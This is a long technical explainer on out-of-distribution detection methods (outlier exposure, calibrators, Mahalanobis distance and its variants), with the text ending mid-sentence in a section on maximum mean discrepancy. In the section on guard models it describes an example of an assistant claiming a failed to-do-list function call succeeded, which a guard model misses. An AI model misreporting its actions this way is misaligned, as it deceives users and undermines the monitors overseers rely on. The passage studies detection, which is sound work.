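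A classifier trained to reject one set of outliers can still accept most near-OOD images, so the choice of training outliers matters. In one experiment, a classifier learned to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from OpenImages, a large and varied photo collection, with its threshold set to accept 95% of new CIFAR-10 images. It accepted none of the new OpenImages photographs and 6.2% of images of house numbers, but it accepted 83.8% of images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other kinds of object. Using the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier instead reduced the CIFAR-100 figure to 60.4%.

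A classifier built on hidden states also depends on what those states contain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained linear classifiers on examples of the outliers they would have to detect, an advantage that a deployed detector would not have. On harder datasets, even these classifiers could not cleanly separate the outliers from familiar images. A network that learns to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks can do so without features that distinguish cats from dogs, so its hidden states for dogs overlap with those for cats. Training a detector on outliers cannot recover information that the main network has discarded, unless the training also changes the main network.

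### Reject classes and detector heads

If the main model is itself a classifier, developers can add a *reject class*. For example, a news classifier with classes for politics, sport and business gets a fourth class, trained on outliers. Grosse and colleagues, in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), used this method against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. Their classifiers for handwritten digits, Android malware and cancer samples detected more than 80% of the adversarial examples. Attackers did better when they built a close copy of the classifier and crafted their inputs against it, but the reject class still caught 60% of those inputs in the worst case. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, notes that the method needs examples of an attack for training, so it remains vulnerable to new attacks.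 The review also questions whether results from such small models would carry over to larger ones.

A reject class offers two possible OOD scores. One is the probability of the reject class, which an ideal classifier would base on the density ratio alone. The alternative is to flag inputs for which no ordinary class gets a high probability. Bitterwolf's team showed that for an ideal classifier this highest probability equals

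P(familiar | x) × max_k P(class k | x, familiar),

so an input passes only if it looks familiar and also fits one of the classes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, switching to this score cut the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted from 72.0% to 55.2%, but raised the share of house numbers accepted from 2.4% to 7.5%. The extra information from the classes makes the detector less dependent on its training outliers, at some cost on inputs that the outliers already cover.

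A *detector head* is a separate output that shares the main model's earlier layers and produces a logit for whether an input is familiar or an outlier. Training updates the shared layers for both this task and the original one. Unlike a reject class, the head can learn from familiar examples that have no class labels. In Bitterwolf's CIFAR-10 tests, the head accepted an average of 19.6% of unfamiliar images across seven collections, compared with 23.5% for a wholly separate classifier. Combining the head with the main classifier's confidence reduced the rate to 16.1%.

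### Outlier exposure

*Outlier exposure* uses stand-in outliers without adding any output. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned ordinary classifiers to be unsure about outliers. For a classifier that gives class k a probability f_k(x), the training loss is

average over familiar x of [ −log f_y(x) ] + λ × average over outliers x′ of [ −(1/K) × Σ_k log f_k(x′) ],

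where y is the correct class and K is the number of classes. The first term rewards correct answers on familiar inputs. The second is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K, on an outlier. The number λ sets the balance, and the team used 1 for text. After training, the maximum softmax probability serves as the detector, as before.

For text, the team used Wikipedia sentences as outliers, then tested the classifiers on unfamiliar texts from other sources. The false positive rates below are for thresholds that catch 90% of the unfamiliar texts.

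| Familiar texts | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Short questions | 0.821 | 0.993 | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 | 74.9% | 27.3% |

These were small recurrent networks, much weaker than current language models, but the gains were large and did not require outliers from the test sources. Bitterwolf's team worked out what an ideal classifier learns from this loss:

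P(class k) = P(familiar | x) × P(class k | x, familiar) + (1 − P(familiar | x)) / K.

Suppose a text has a 20% probability of being a familiar kind of article and, if it is familiar, an 84% probability of being about politics. With three classes, the remaining 80% is divided equally among them, so the probability for politics becomes 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8/3, or about 0.43. The classifier's confidence now includes an estimate of familiarity, which still depends on the outliers chosen for training.

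Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the method to language models trained on the Penn Treebank text collection. They trained the models to spread probability evenly over all next tokens on Wikipedia text. For a model that predicts words, AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.992. This training could suit a model with a narrow task, but it would damage a general assistant, which needs to predict Wikipedia text well.

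### Choosing and generating outliers

In experiments by Hendrycks's team, the variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outlier images from 30 CIFAR-100 classes worked better than images from ten, but going beyond 50 classes barely helped. The team often used only about 1% of a web collection of 80 million images, and using only 50,000 images made detection negligibly worse. The source of the outliers could also matter little, since replacing Wikipedia with Project Gutenberg books changed the AUROC for film reviews only from 0.893 to 0.901.

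Outliers that are too easy to recognise produce weak detectors. If every outlier has odd formatting, for example, a classifier can achieve a low loss from formatting alone, without learning anything about content. Hendrycks and colleagues found that preprocessing the Wikipedia text to resemble the familiar text improved detection significantly. Giving extra weight to the hardest outliers improved results on difficult cases but made the detector slightly worse at catching obvious noise.

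Artificial outliers performed worse than real ones. When the team used familiar images with added random noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. They also used a generative network to produce images close to the boundaries between classes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, these images raised the false positive rate at 95% recall from 32.3% to 37.3%, although AUROC improved slightly. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers lowered the rate to 11.8%.

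Language models can now write fluent outliers on request, unlike the earlier methods based on noise or image generators. The density ratio suggests that if a language model writes all the outliers and people write all the familiar texts, the classifier can succeed by recognising machine-written prose. Having the same model write or paraphrase both groups would reduce that difference, but the outliers would still cover only the kinds of text the developer's instructions led the model to produce.

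### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

An auxiliary classifier can instead learn to predict whether the main model's answer is correct. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) calls such a classifier a *calibrator*. The paper's main model answered questions by selecting a phrase from a passage, and was trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. It answered about 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly, and between 40% and 48% on four of five other question sets. A detector that rejected every unfamiliar input would have discarded the correct answers on those four sets.

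The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest answer probabilities. Its training data contained 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one unfamiliar set, each labelled by whether the model had answered correctly. The team tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a different unfamiliar set, and repeated the training and testing for all 20 ordered pairs of the five unfamiliar sets.

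The system had to answer as many questions as possible while getting 80% of its answers right. With the model's top probability as the confidence score, it could answer 48.2% of questions. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD raised this to 53.7%, and adding the known unfamiliar set raised it to 56.1%. A perfect judge of the model's answers would have reached 74.9%. The top probability did poorly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy on different data. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on unfamiliar questions.

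Training a calibrator on one shift helped most when the next shift was similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA both take their passages from web snippets, and training on either helped with the other. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Like OOD classifiers, calibrators therefore depend on the examples their developers foresaw, although their labels more closely match the goal of avoiding wrong answers.

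### Whether familiar data alone is enough

Since stand-in outliers can mislead, it would be better if a detector could learn from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when this is possible. In the simplest version of their set-up, an algorithm sees a sample of familiar inputs and picks a detector from a fixed family, such as all neural networks of a given shape. If a share α of future inputs is OOD, the detector's risk is

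R(α) = (1 − α) × error rate on familiar inputs + α × error rate on OOD inputs.

Each possible situation pairs a familiar source with an OOD source. The problem is *learnable* for a collection of these pairs if a single algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest in the family as the sample grows. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every pair and every α.

Fang's team proved that no training method can reliably approach the lowest risk achievable within a family of detectors for every possible pair of familiar and OOD sources, provided the family contains at least two different detectors. The obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either source. In the extreme case, the two sources are identical. If a share α of inputs is OOD, accepting everything then has a risk of α, and rejecting everything has a risk of 1 − α. Accepting everything is best when 10%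 of inputs are OOD, and rejecting everything is best when 90% are, with a risk of 0.1 in each case. But α can't be estimated from the familiar sample, and any single detector has a risk of at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

A second theorem covers all pairs of sources that share no inputs, and proves the problem still unlearnable under three conditions. Each input must be flagged by some detector in the family. There must be no limit on how many distinct inputs a detector in the family can accept. The family must also have a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its detectors can label in every possible combination. Ordinary neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough to make supervised learning possible, but it is not enough here because the OOD source could lie in any gap between the familiar examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024)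 proved similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so choosing a better threshold would not remove the difficulty.

Several restrictions make the problem learnable again:

- The number of possible inputs is finite, the sources do not overlap and the network is large enough. For standard fully connected networks, a finite number of inputs is also necessary if the collection includes every non-overlapping pair.
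- There are only finitely many possible familiar sources, and for each one a single detector can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every OOD source that might accompany it. This result also assumes that the inputs are bounded.
- The combined density of the two sources stays between fixed positive limits over a region of finite size, some detector in the family makes no errors, and the family is not too complex.

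Text of limited length meets the requirement of finitely many inputs, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 tokens, so the guarantee has little practical value.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by letting the necessary sample size depend on the situation. They also placed no limit on the family of detectors. Even then, the absence of overlap was not enough, which disproved a conjecture from Fang's team. Further assumptions did help:

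| Assumption | Learnable if sample size can vary by situation? | Learnable with one sample size for all? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ between the sources | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a region of limited width |
| No overlap, and one source has a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on width |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs form a convex region (one without dents or holes) and have a density | Yes | No, even with that limit |

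If every OOD input is more than τ away from every possible familiar input, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training sample grows. This fits experiments in which far-OOD inputs are easier to detect than near-OOD inputs, whose distribution may overlap with the familiar one. Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question.

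The theorems allow good detectors for particular uses, but show that success needs an assumption about how OOD inputs differ from familiar ones. Stand-in outliers are one way to supply that assumption. If future OOD inputs come from the same source as the stand-ins, the task becomes ordinary supervised learning, but its guarantees do not extend to inputs from other sources.

### How a guard model differs

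A guard model can use the same architecture as an auxiliary OOD classifier, but it learns from the labels "safe" and "unsafe" instead of "familiar" and "outlier". By the same derivation as before, an ideal guard model's logit is

log( p_unsafe(x) / p_safe(x) ) + constant,

where both densities describe the guard model's own training data. A common type of scam should get a high score from a guard model and a low one from an OOD classifier whose reference set includes such scams. A harmless request in a language missing from the training data should get the reverse.

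Both densities in the guard model's ratio are close to zero on an input unlike any in the training data. The model's score for such an input has almost no effect on its training loss, so training does little to correct it. The score still depends on features from pretraining and on patterns in the labelled examples, but several rules can fit the training data equally well and disagree about a new input.

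Feng and colleagues give an example involving function calls, which are requests that an assistant sends to other software. In their training data, the calls always succeed and the conversations are labelled "safe". In the test conversation, a user wants to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list, and the call fails, but the assistant says it succeeded. Both "function calls are safe" and "honest reports of function calls are safe" fit the training data. The guard model in the example follows the first, broader rule and misses the deception. An OOD detector can flag the conversation because the error message is unfamiliar, but it could equally flag a conversation in which the assistant reported the error honestly.

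## Mahalanobis distance in a model's hidden states

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's hidden state lies from those of a reference set of familiar inputs. Its basic form needs only these familiar examples, whereas a classifier trained on stand-in outliers may miss inputs that don't resemble them. The method works well if the hidden states of familiar inputs form a roughly elliptical cloud and those of unfamiliar inputs fall outside it, which is true of only some models.

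### Distance in units of spread

Let z be the vector that represents an input, μ the mean of the reference set's vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Researchers usually use the squared value as the OOD score, since taking the square root would not change the ranking.

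Suppose two uncorrelated features have a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula then divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adds the results. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in Euclidean distance, but the first has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is one standard deviation from the mean, and the second has 2²/0.25 = 16, which is four standard deviations.

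Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between features. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1.05 and the point (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20. Neither coordinate of (1, −1) is unusual by itself, but familiar inputs that are high on one feature are nearly always high on the other.

Rotating the axes reduces the correlated case to the simple one. Every covariance matrix has perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_d, called eigenvectors, along which the familiar data is uncorrelated. If the variance along uᵢ is λᵢ, then

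MD(z) = Σᵢ (uᵢ · (z − μ))² / λᵢ.

The score is very sensitive to directions in which familiar inputs hardly vary. A deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the score in a direction with a variance of 1, but adds 100 in a direction with a variance of 0.0001.

If the familiar vectors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the distance also measures probability density:

−log p(z) = ½ MD(z) + constant.

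Ranking inputs by distance is then the same as ranking them by how improbable their hidden states are. The average squared distance over the reference set equals the number of dimensions d, because each of the d terms in the sum averages 1. With Gaussian vectors of 1,024 numbers, about 95% of familiar inputs would have squared distances between roughly 935 and 1,115. A vector exactly at the mean would score 0 and look more familiar than any real text, although no real text is likely to produce it. Ranking images by probability has the same weakness. Because the average depends on d, a threshold chosen for one model also does not carry over to a model with longer vectors.

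### One mean for each class

A classifier's familiar inputs usually form several clouds, one per class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed a separate mean μ_c for each class c. They estimated a single covariance matrix from the deviation of every training example from its own class mean. For an input x with features f(x), the OOD score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

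score(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The shared covariance comes from a connection with softmax. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. This leaves a linear function of f for each class, the same form as a softmax classifier's logits. Mahalanobis distance keeps the first term, which grows as the input moves away from all the data.

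For example, two equally common classes might have means of −2 and 2 on a single feature f, each with a variance of 1. At f = 2, the classifier gives the second class a probability of 99.97%. At f = 20, the probability is even closer to 1, but the squared distance to the nearer mean has risen from 0 to 324. The distance can therefore flag an out-of-distribution input even when softmax confidence is high.

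Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work on features with other shapes, so this connection doesn't prove that real features are Gaussian. Lee's team offered experimental support by showing that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the original classifier.

They also made two additions to the basic score. One, similar to the step in ODIN, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class mean:

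x̂ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓ distance to the nearest class mean).

The other addition computes a distance at several layers of the network, each with its own means and covariance, and takes a weighted sum of the distances. The team tested each addition on a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The middle column of the table gives the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is the share of house numbers detected when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

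| Method | House numbers detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| With shifted pixels | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| With both additions | 96.4% | 0.991 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence but not ODIN. Much of the full method's success came from the additions, which also needed tuning. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and the house numbers to choose ε and to fit the layer weights by logistic regression. The full method was therefore partly an auxiliary classifier, trained on the same kind of outlier it then had to detect.

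The team repeated the test, tuning on familiar images and adversarially altered copies of them instead of real outliers. Detection fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For the same type of network trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN, tuned the same way, detected 40.3% and 12.2%.

### Requests that a dialogue system does not support

Class means are also easy to use with text classifiers. A dialogue system may sort requests into *intents*, such as checking the weather or sending a message, and should reject requests that fit none of them. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) trained several text encoders to recognise intents, using only supported requests, and then applied the plain nearest-class distance.

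The best encoder tested was RoBERTa, a pretrained network that turns text into vectors. On CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 intents, switching from maximum softmax probability to Mahalanobis distance raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 0.971 to 0.984. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unsupported requests, the share of supported requests wrongly rejected fell from 11.6% to 6.8%. AUROC also rose on two other collections, from 0.993 to 0.998 on ROSTD and from 0.953 to 0.976 on SNIPS.

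The gain depended on the encoder. With a small convolutional network on SNIPS, Mahalanobis distance lowered the average AUROC from 0.937 to 0.871, although results varied widely between runs. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's success to how its vectors are arranged after training. On CLINC150, its class means were on average at right angles to one another, and requests lay close to the mean of their own class. The convolutional network's class means pointed in more similar directions.

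Many of the remaining errors involved requests close in meaning to a supported intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read one. It also matched a question about Jennifer Aniston's age to the intent for asking the system how old it is. Some apparent errors were labelling mistakes in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast marked as unsupported.

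### Summaries and translations

Summarisation and translation models have no classes, so Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the averaged encoder vectors of all familiar inputs. They fitted a second Gaussian to the decoder's vectors for the human-written summaries or translations in the training data. A new input therefore has two scores, an *input distance* for the source text and an *output distance* for the text the model generates from it.

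They also adapted *relative Mahalanobis distance*, which an earlier paper had developed for classifiers. It subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of text:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

The background was C4 web text for summarisation and ParaCrawl, a web collection of paired English and French sentences, for translation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a BBC article on a rare subject has a squared distance of 1,300 from the BBC Gaussian and 1,500 from the background, while a recipe from the web has distances of 1,150 and 1,000. By plain distance, the BBC article is less familiar than the recipe, because it has features that would be unusual in any collection. Subtracting the background distance gives −200 for the article and 150 for the recipe, which correctly ranks the recipe as less familiar.

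For the output background, Ren's team used summaries or translations that the model generated from the web texts, so they didn't need human-written ones. Using generated outputs may also help detection, since a model's output on unsuitable inputs often has faults that good summaries lack.

The table gives AUROCs for the BBC summariser. The classifier is the logistic regression from the previous section. Newsroom contains articles from 38 news publishers.

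| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | SAMSum chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input: relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Input: classifier logit | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Output: perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Output: Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output: relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
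| Output: classifier logit | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

All the distance scores detected chats and Reddit stories almost perfectly. News from other publishers was harder to detect, and the plain input distance did much worse on it than the output distance. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because poor summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from the human-written summaries in the training data. For translation, the input scores were generally better.

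The classifier had the highest AUROC on both news collections, but relative distance was better at separating near OOD from far OOD texts, placing other publishers' news between BBC articles and the chats. The team therefore used relative distance in their later tests of when a model should withhold its output.

Relative distance and the classifier are closely related. If both collections are Gaussian, half the relative distance equals log(p₀(z) / p(z)) plus a constant, and this log density ratio is what an ideal classifier learns. If the two Gaussians also have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel and the score becomes a weighted sum of the features, as in logistic regression, while separate covariances allow a curved boundary. The plain version has the advantage of needing only familiar text. Relative distance also needs background text, and its results depend partly on what that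 text contains.

Hofmann and colleagues later repeated the summarisation experiment. Most results for the CNN and Daily Mail articles were similar to the original ones, including an AUROC of 0.417 for perplexity and 0.934 for relative output distance. But plain output distance reached only 0.627, compared with 0.944 in the original, possibly because the original Gaussian described human-written summaries, while Hofmann's method took its vectors from the model's own decoding of each article. Plain output distance may therefore be more sensitive to details of the set-up than the relative version.

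### The legal texts that looked familiar

On the legal texts that Ren's team gave their translation model, the AUROC for input scores was 0.511 with plain distance, 0.389 with relative distance and 0.485 with the classifier. Output scores did no better. When the team used C4 sentences instead of ParaCrawl as the background, the AUROC for relative input distance fell to 0.269, which means that a legal sentence looked more familiar than a held-out sentence from the training source in about 73% of pairs.

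The detector probably missed the legal texts because their vocabulary overlaps heavily with that of the training data. The quality of the translations supports this explanation. The model's BLEURT score on the legal texts was 0.781, higher than on any other collection in the study, including held-out sentences from the training source. Experimenters who define OOD by source must count these texts as misses, but flagging them would have withheld some of the model's best translations. An operator who wants to exclude legal documents for another reason, such as liability, would need a classifier for legal text.

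### Layers and tokens

Developers who build a Mahalanobis detector must choose which layers to use. Lee and colleagues found that lower layers often separated unfamiliar images better than the final layer did, but they needed examples of outliers or adversarial images to decide how much weight to give each layer. Ren and colleagues avoided this tuning by using only the final layer.

A text also has one vector per token, and averaging these can hide what makes the text unfamiliar, as in the two-token example from Hofmann's team. Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one that differs by direction. For a direction w, token s with vector z_s gets the weight

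a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w·z_t),

where β controls how strongly the average favours tokens that point along w. AP-OOD adds up a_s × (w·z_s) over the tokens, subtracts the corresponding value for the whole reference set and squares the result. The OOD score combines these squares over many directions.

In the two-token example, with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have w·z values of 2 and −2. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average is 1.93. The unfamiliar text's tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a value of 0, so their average is 0. The reference set's value is also 1.93, so the squared difference is 0 for the familiar text and about 3.7 for the unfamiliar one. If β is 0, every token has the same weight, and with enough directions AP-OOD reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

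AP-OOD learns its directions by making the distances of familiar texts small, with a penalty that stops the direction vectors from shrinking to zero. For CNN and Daily Mail articles given to the BBC summariser, it raised the input AUROC from 0.690 to 0.975. At a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, the share of CNN and Daily Mail articles wrongly accepted fell from 92.2% to 12.9%. In translation, the average AUROC rose much less, from 0.710 to 0.748. Hofmann and colleagues chose β and the number of directions by testing on C4 text, so even the version trained only on familiar data used some outliers.

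Both methods take little time compared with running the model. For a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each, Mahalanobis distance took 0.5 milliseconds and AP-OOD took 6.6. The summariser's encoder took 28 milliseconds, and generating the summaries took about 35 seconds. Using an input score can therefore save nearly all the computation on a rejected text, while an output score is available only after the model has generated some text.

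### Estimating the covariance

The summariser's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so their covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries. The matrix cannot be inverted unless there are more examples than dimensions, so Hofmann's team could not compute relative distance with fewer than 1,024 background texts. Their other detectors trained on outliers, including logistic regression, separated chats and Reddit stories from BBC articles almost perfectly with only eight background texts.

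A small sample tends to understate the variance in some directions, and dividing by a variance that is too small inflates the distance. For Gaussian data in 1,024 dimensions, the examples used to estimate the covariance would have an average squared distance of 1,024. New inputs from the same distribution would average about 2,100 if the covariance came from 2,000 examples, and about 1,140 if it came from 10,000. Developers therefore need to set the threshold on familiar texts that they did not use to estimate the covariance, or the detector will reject too many new ones.

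Adding a small constant λ to the variance in every direction is a common way to make the covariance matrix invertible and limit the effect of badly estimated directions. It also weakens any real signal in those directions. If the estimated variance in some direction is 0.0001, a squared deviation there has a weight of 10,000, and adding λ = 0.01 reduces that weight to 99. Sharing one covariance matrix across classes also helps, because a class with few examples then needs only its own mean.

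Lee and colleagues add a class to the reference set by computing its mean and averaging its covariance into the shared matrix, without retraining the network. This assumes that the existing features can distinguish the new class from the others.

### Fine-tuned or pretrained features

Fine-tuning a model to recognise intents brings the hidden states of requests with the same intent closer together, which suits measuring distance to class means. It also requires labels and a separate version of the model. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether larger pretrained models make fine-tuning unnecessary. They averaged the hidden states of each text and fitted one Gaussian to the averages from unlabelled familiar texts, adding a small constant to the variances.

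| Pretrained model | AUROC on CLINC150 | AUROC on SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.903 | 0.951 |

Scale clearly helped on CLINC150, where the unfamiliar requests resemble the familiar ones. On SST, where the unfamiliar texts came from entirely different collections, BERT had the highest score, although it is a text encoder far older than the Qwen3 family of text-generating models.

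Barkley and colleagues also compared Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate detector that trains a small diffusion model on the hidden states. With the largest Qwen3 model, the two methods scored almost the same on both collections, at 0.903 and 0.900 on CLINC150. The researchers conclude that the choice of detector matters less as pretrained models improve.

Fine-tuning with labels still appears to have an advantage on near-OOD requests. Qwen3's score of 0.903 beat every fine-tuned method in Barkley's comparison, the best of which scored 0.821, but those methods were not trained on intent labels. Podolskiy and colleagues had reached 0.973 on CLINC150 with a BERT model fine-tuned on the labels and a separate mean for each intent. The two papers may differ in other details, but the gap suggests that an operator who already has labelled requests should use them.

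### When the length of a vector distorts the distance

Mahalanobis distance can work poorly on the hidden states of even a strong model. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. SwinV2 was more accurate than a vision transformer (ViT), at 87.1% against 84.5%. But when thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images with SwinV2's features and 31.3% with the ViT's.

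They traced the difference to the *norm*, or length, of the feature vectors. In many dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian nearly all have similar lengths. The ViT's features roughly fit this pattern, but SwinV2's lengths varied widely within and between classes, so one covariance matrix could not describe all its classes well. Longer vectors got higher OOD scores whether or not the image was familiar, so the detector classified unfamiliar images with short vectors as familiar. This also helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes miss plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

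The remedy is to divide each vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance. The vector (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). This brought each class's variances closer to the shared ones in SwinV2, cutting a measure of the difference from 0.26 to 0.12, and left the ViT's score at 0.05. Müller and Hein report that normalising consistently improved detection across 44 image models. But it discards the length, so it would lose useful information in any model where length helps to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

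### Why results vary between models

The score also ignores the distances to all classes except the nearest. Kim and Yoon (2026) found in *MahaVar* that familiar images tend to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, while unfamiliar images have more even distances. Suppose one image has squared distances of 40, 100 and 100 from three class means, and another has 40, 50 and 60. The usual score is 40 for both, but the variance of the squared distances is 800 for the first and about 67 for the second. MahaVar treats a high variance as evidence that an image is familiar, and combines it with the nearest distance.

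The pattern should be strongest when training has packed each class tightly around its mean and spaced the means evenly. Fully even spacing of C classes requires at least C − 1 dimensions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a common ViT has only 768 features. Kim and Yoon found that the variance separated familiar from unfamiliar images less clearly in this setting. The method also has no direct counterpart for a summariser, which has no class means.

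Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) looked for properties of the familiar data that predict how well a Mahalanobis detector works in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. They split the distance into separate directions and recomputed the detector's errors using only some of them. Some image models needed only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of them. For one ViT, the best results came mainly from the low-variance directions, which the formula weights most heavily and which are hardest to estimate. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of detection performance.

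The best predictor of detection performance they found was the product of two quantities, both measured on familiar images alone. One is *local intrinsic dimensionality*, roughly the number of independent directions in which an image's nearest neighbours differ from it. The other is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the direction where it is largest to the direction where it is smallest. Models with a lower product tended to have better detection. Neither quantity was enough to predict performance alone, because each can compensate for the other. This is a correlation across models, so it does not guarantee how well detection will work for any particular one.

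Janiak and colleagues used the product to choose how strongly to normalise the features:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β,

where ‖z‖ is the vector's length. This β is unrelated to the one in AP-OOD. At β = 0 the vector is unchanged, and at β = 1 its length becomes 1, as in Mahalanobis++. At β = 0.5, a vector of length 9 is shortened to length 3, so some of the variation in length remains. The best value differed between models and datasets. Choosing β from familiar images alone usually gave better results than leaving the features unchanged or normalising them fully.

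These geometry studies all used image models, but Mahalanobis results vary widely for language models too. Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small model that generates text, using its broad pretraining data as the reference set. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.678 across five collections, compared with 0.776 for input perplexity. The distance's AUROC was 0.979 for tweets but 0.353 for 4chan forum posts, which tended to look more familiar than the model's own pretraining data.

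## Maximum mean discrepancy: comparing batches of inputs

Some changes in a model's inputs can't be detected by checking each input separately. Suppose refund requests rise from 10% to 30% of the messages that a customer-service chatbot receives. A Mahalanobis detector is unlikely to flag any of these requests, because each resembles others in the reference set. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect the change because it compares a whole batch of new inputs with the reference set. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) turned MMD into a statistical test in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. The test can indicate that a batch differs from the reference set, but it does not by itself identify the inputs responsible.

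### Kernels and mean embeddings

MMD starts from a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2σ²) ),

where x and y are vectors, such as hidden states, and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls toward 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* σ controls how quickly it falls.

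Every valid kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(x), possibly an infinite one, such that k(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y). The *mean embedding* of a source P, written μ_P, is the average of φ(x) over all inputs from P. For example, if the features of a number x are x and x², the mean embedding contains the averages of x and x². These determine the mean and variance but nothing else, so two sources with the same mean and variance have the same embedding even if their distributions have different shapes. A kernel is called *characteristic* if any two different sources have different embeddings under it. The Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many features, is characteristic.

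MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings. Squaring it and multiplying out gives

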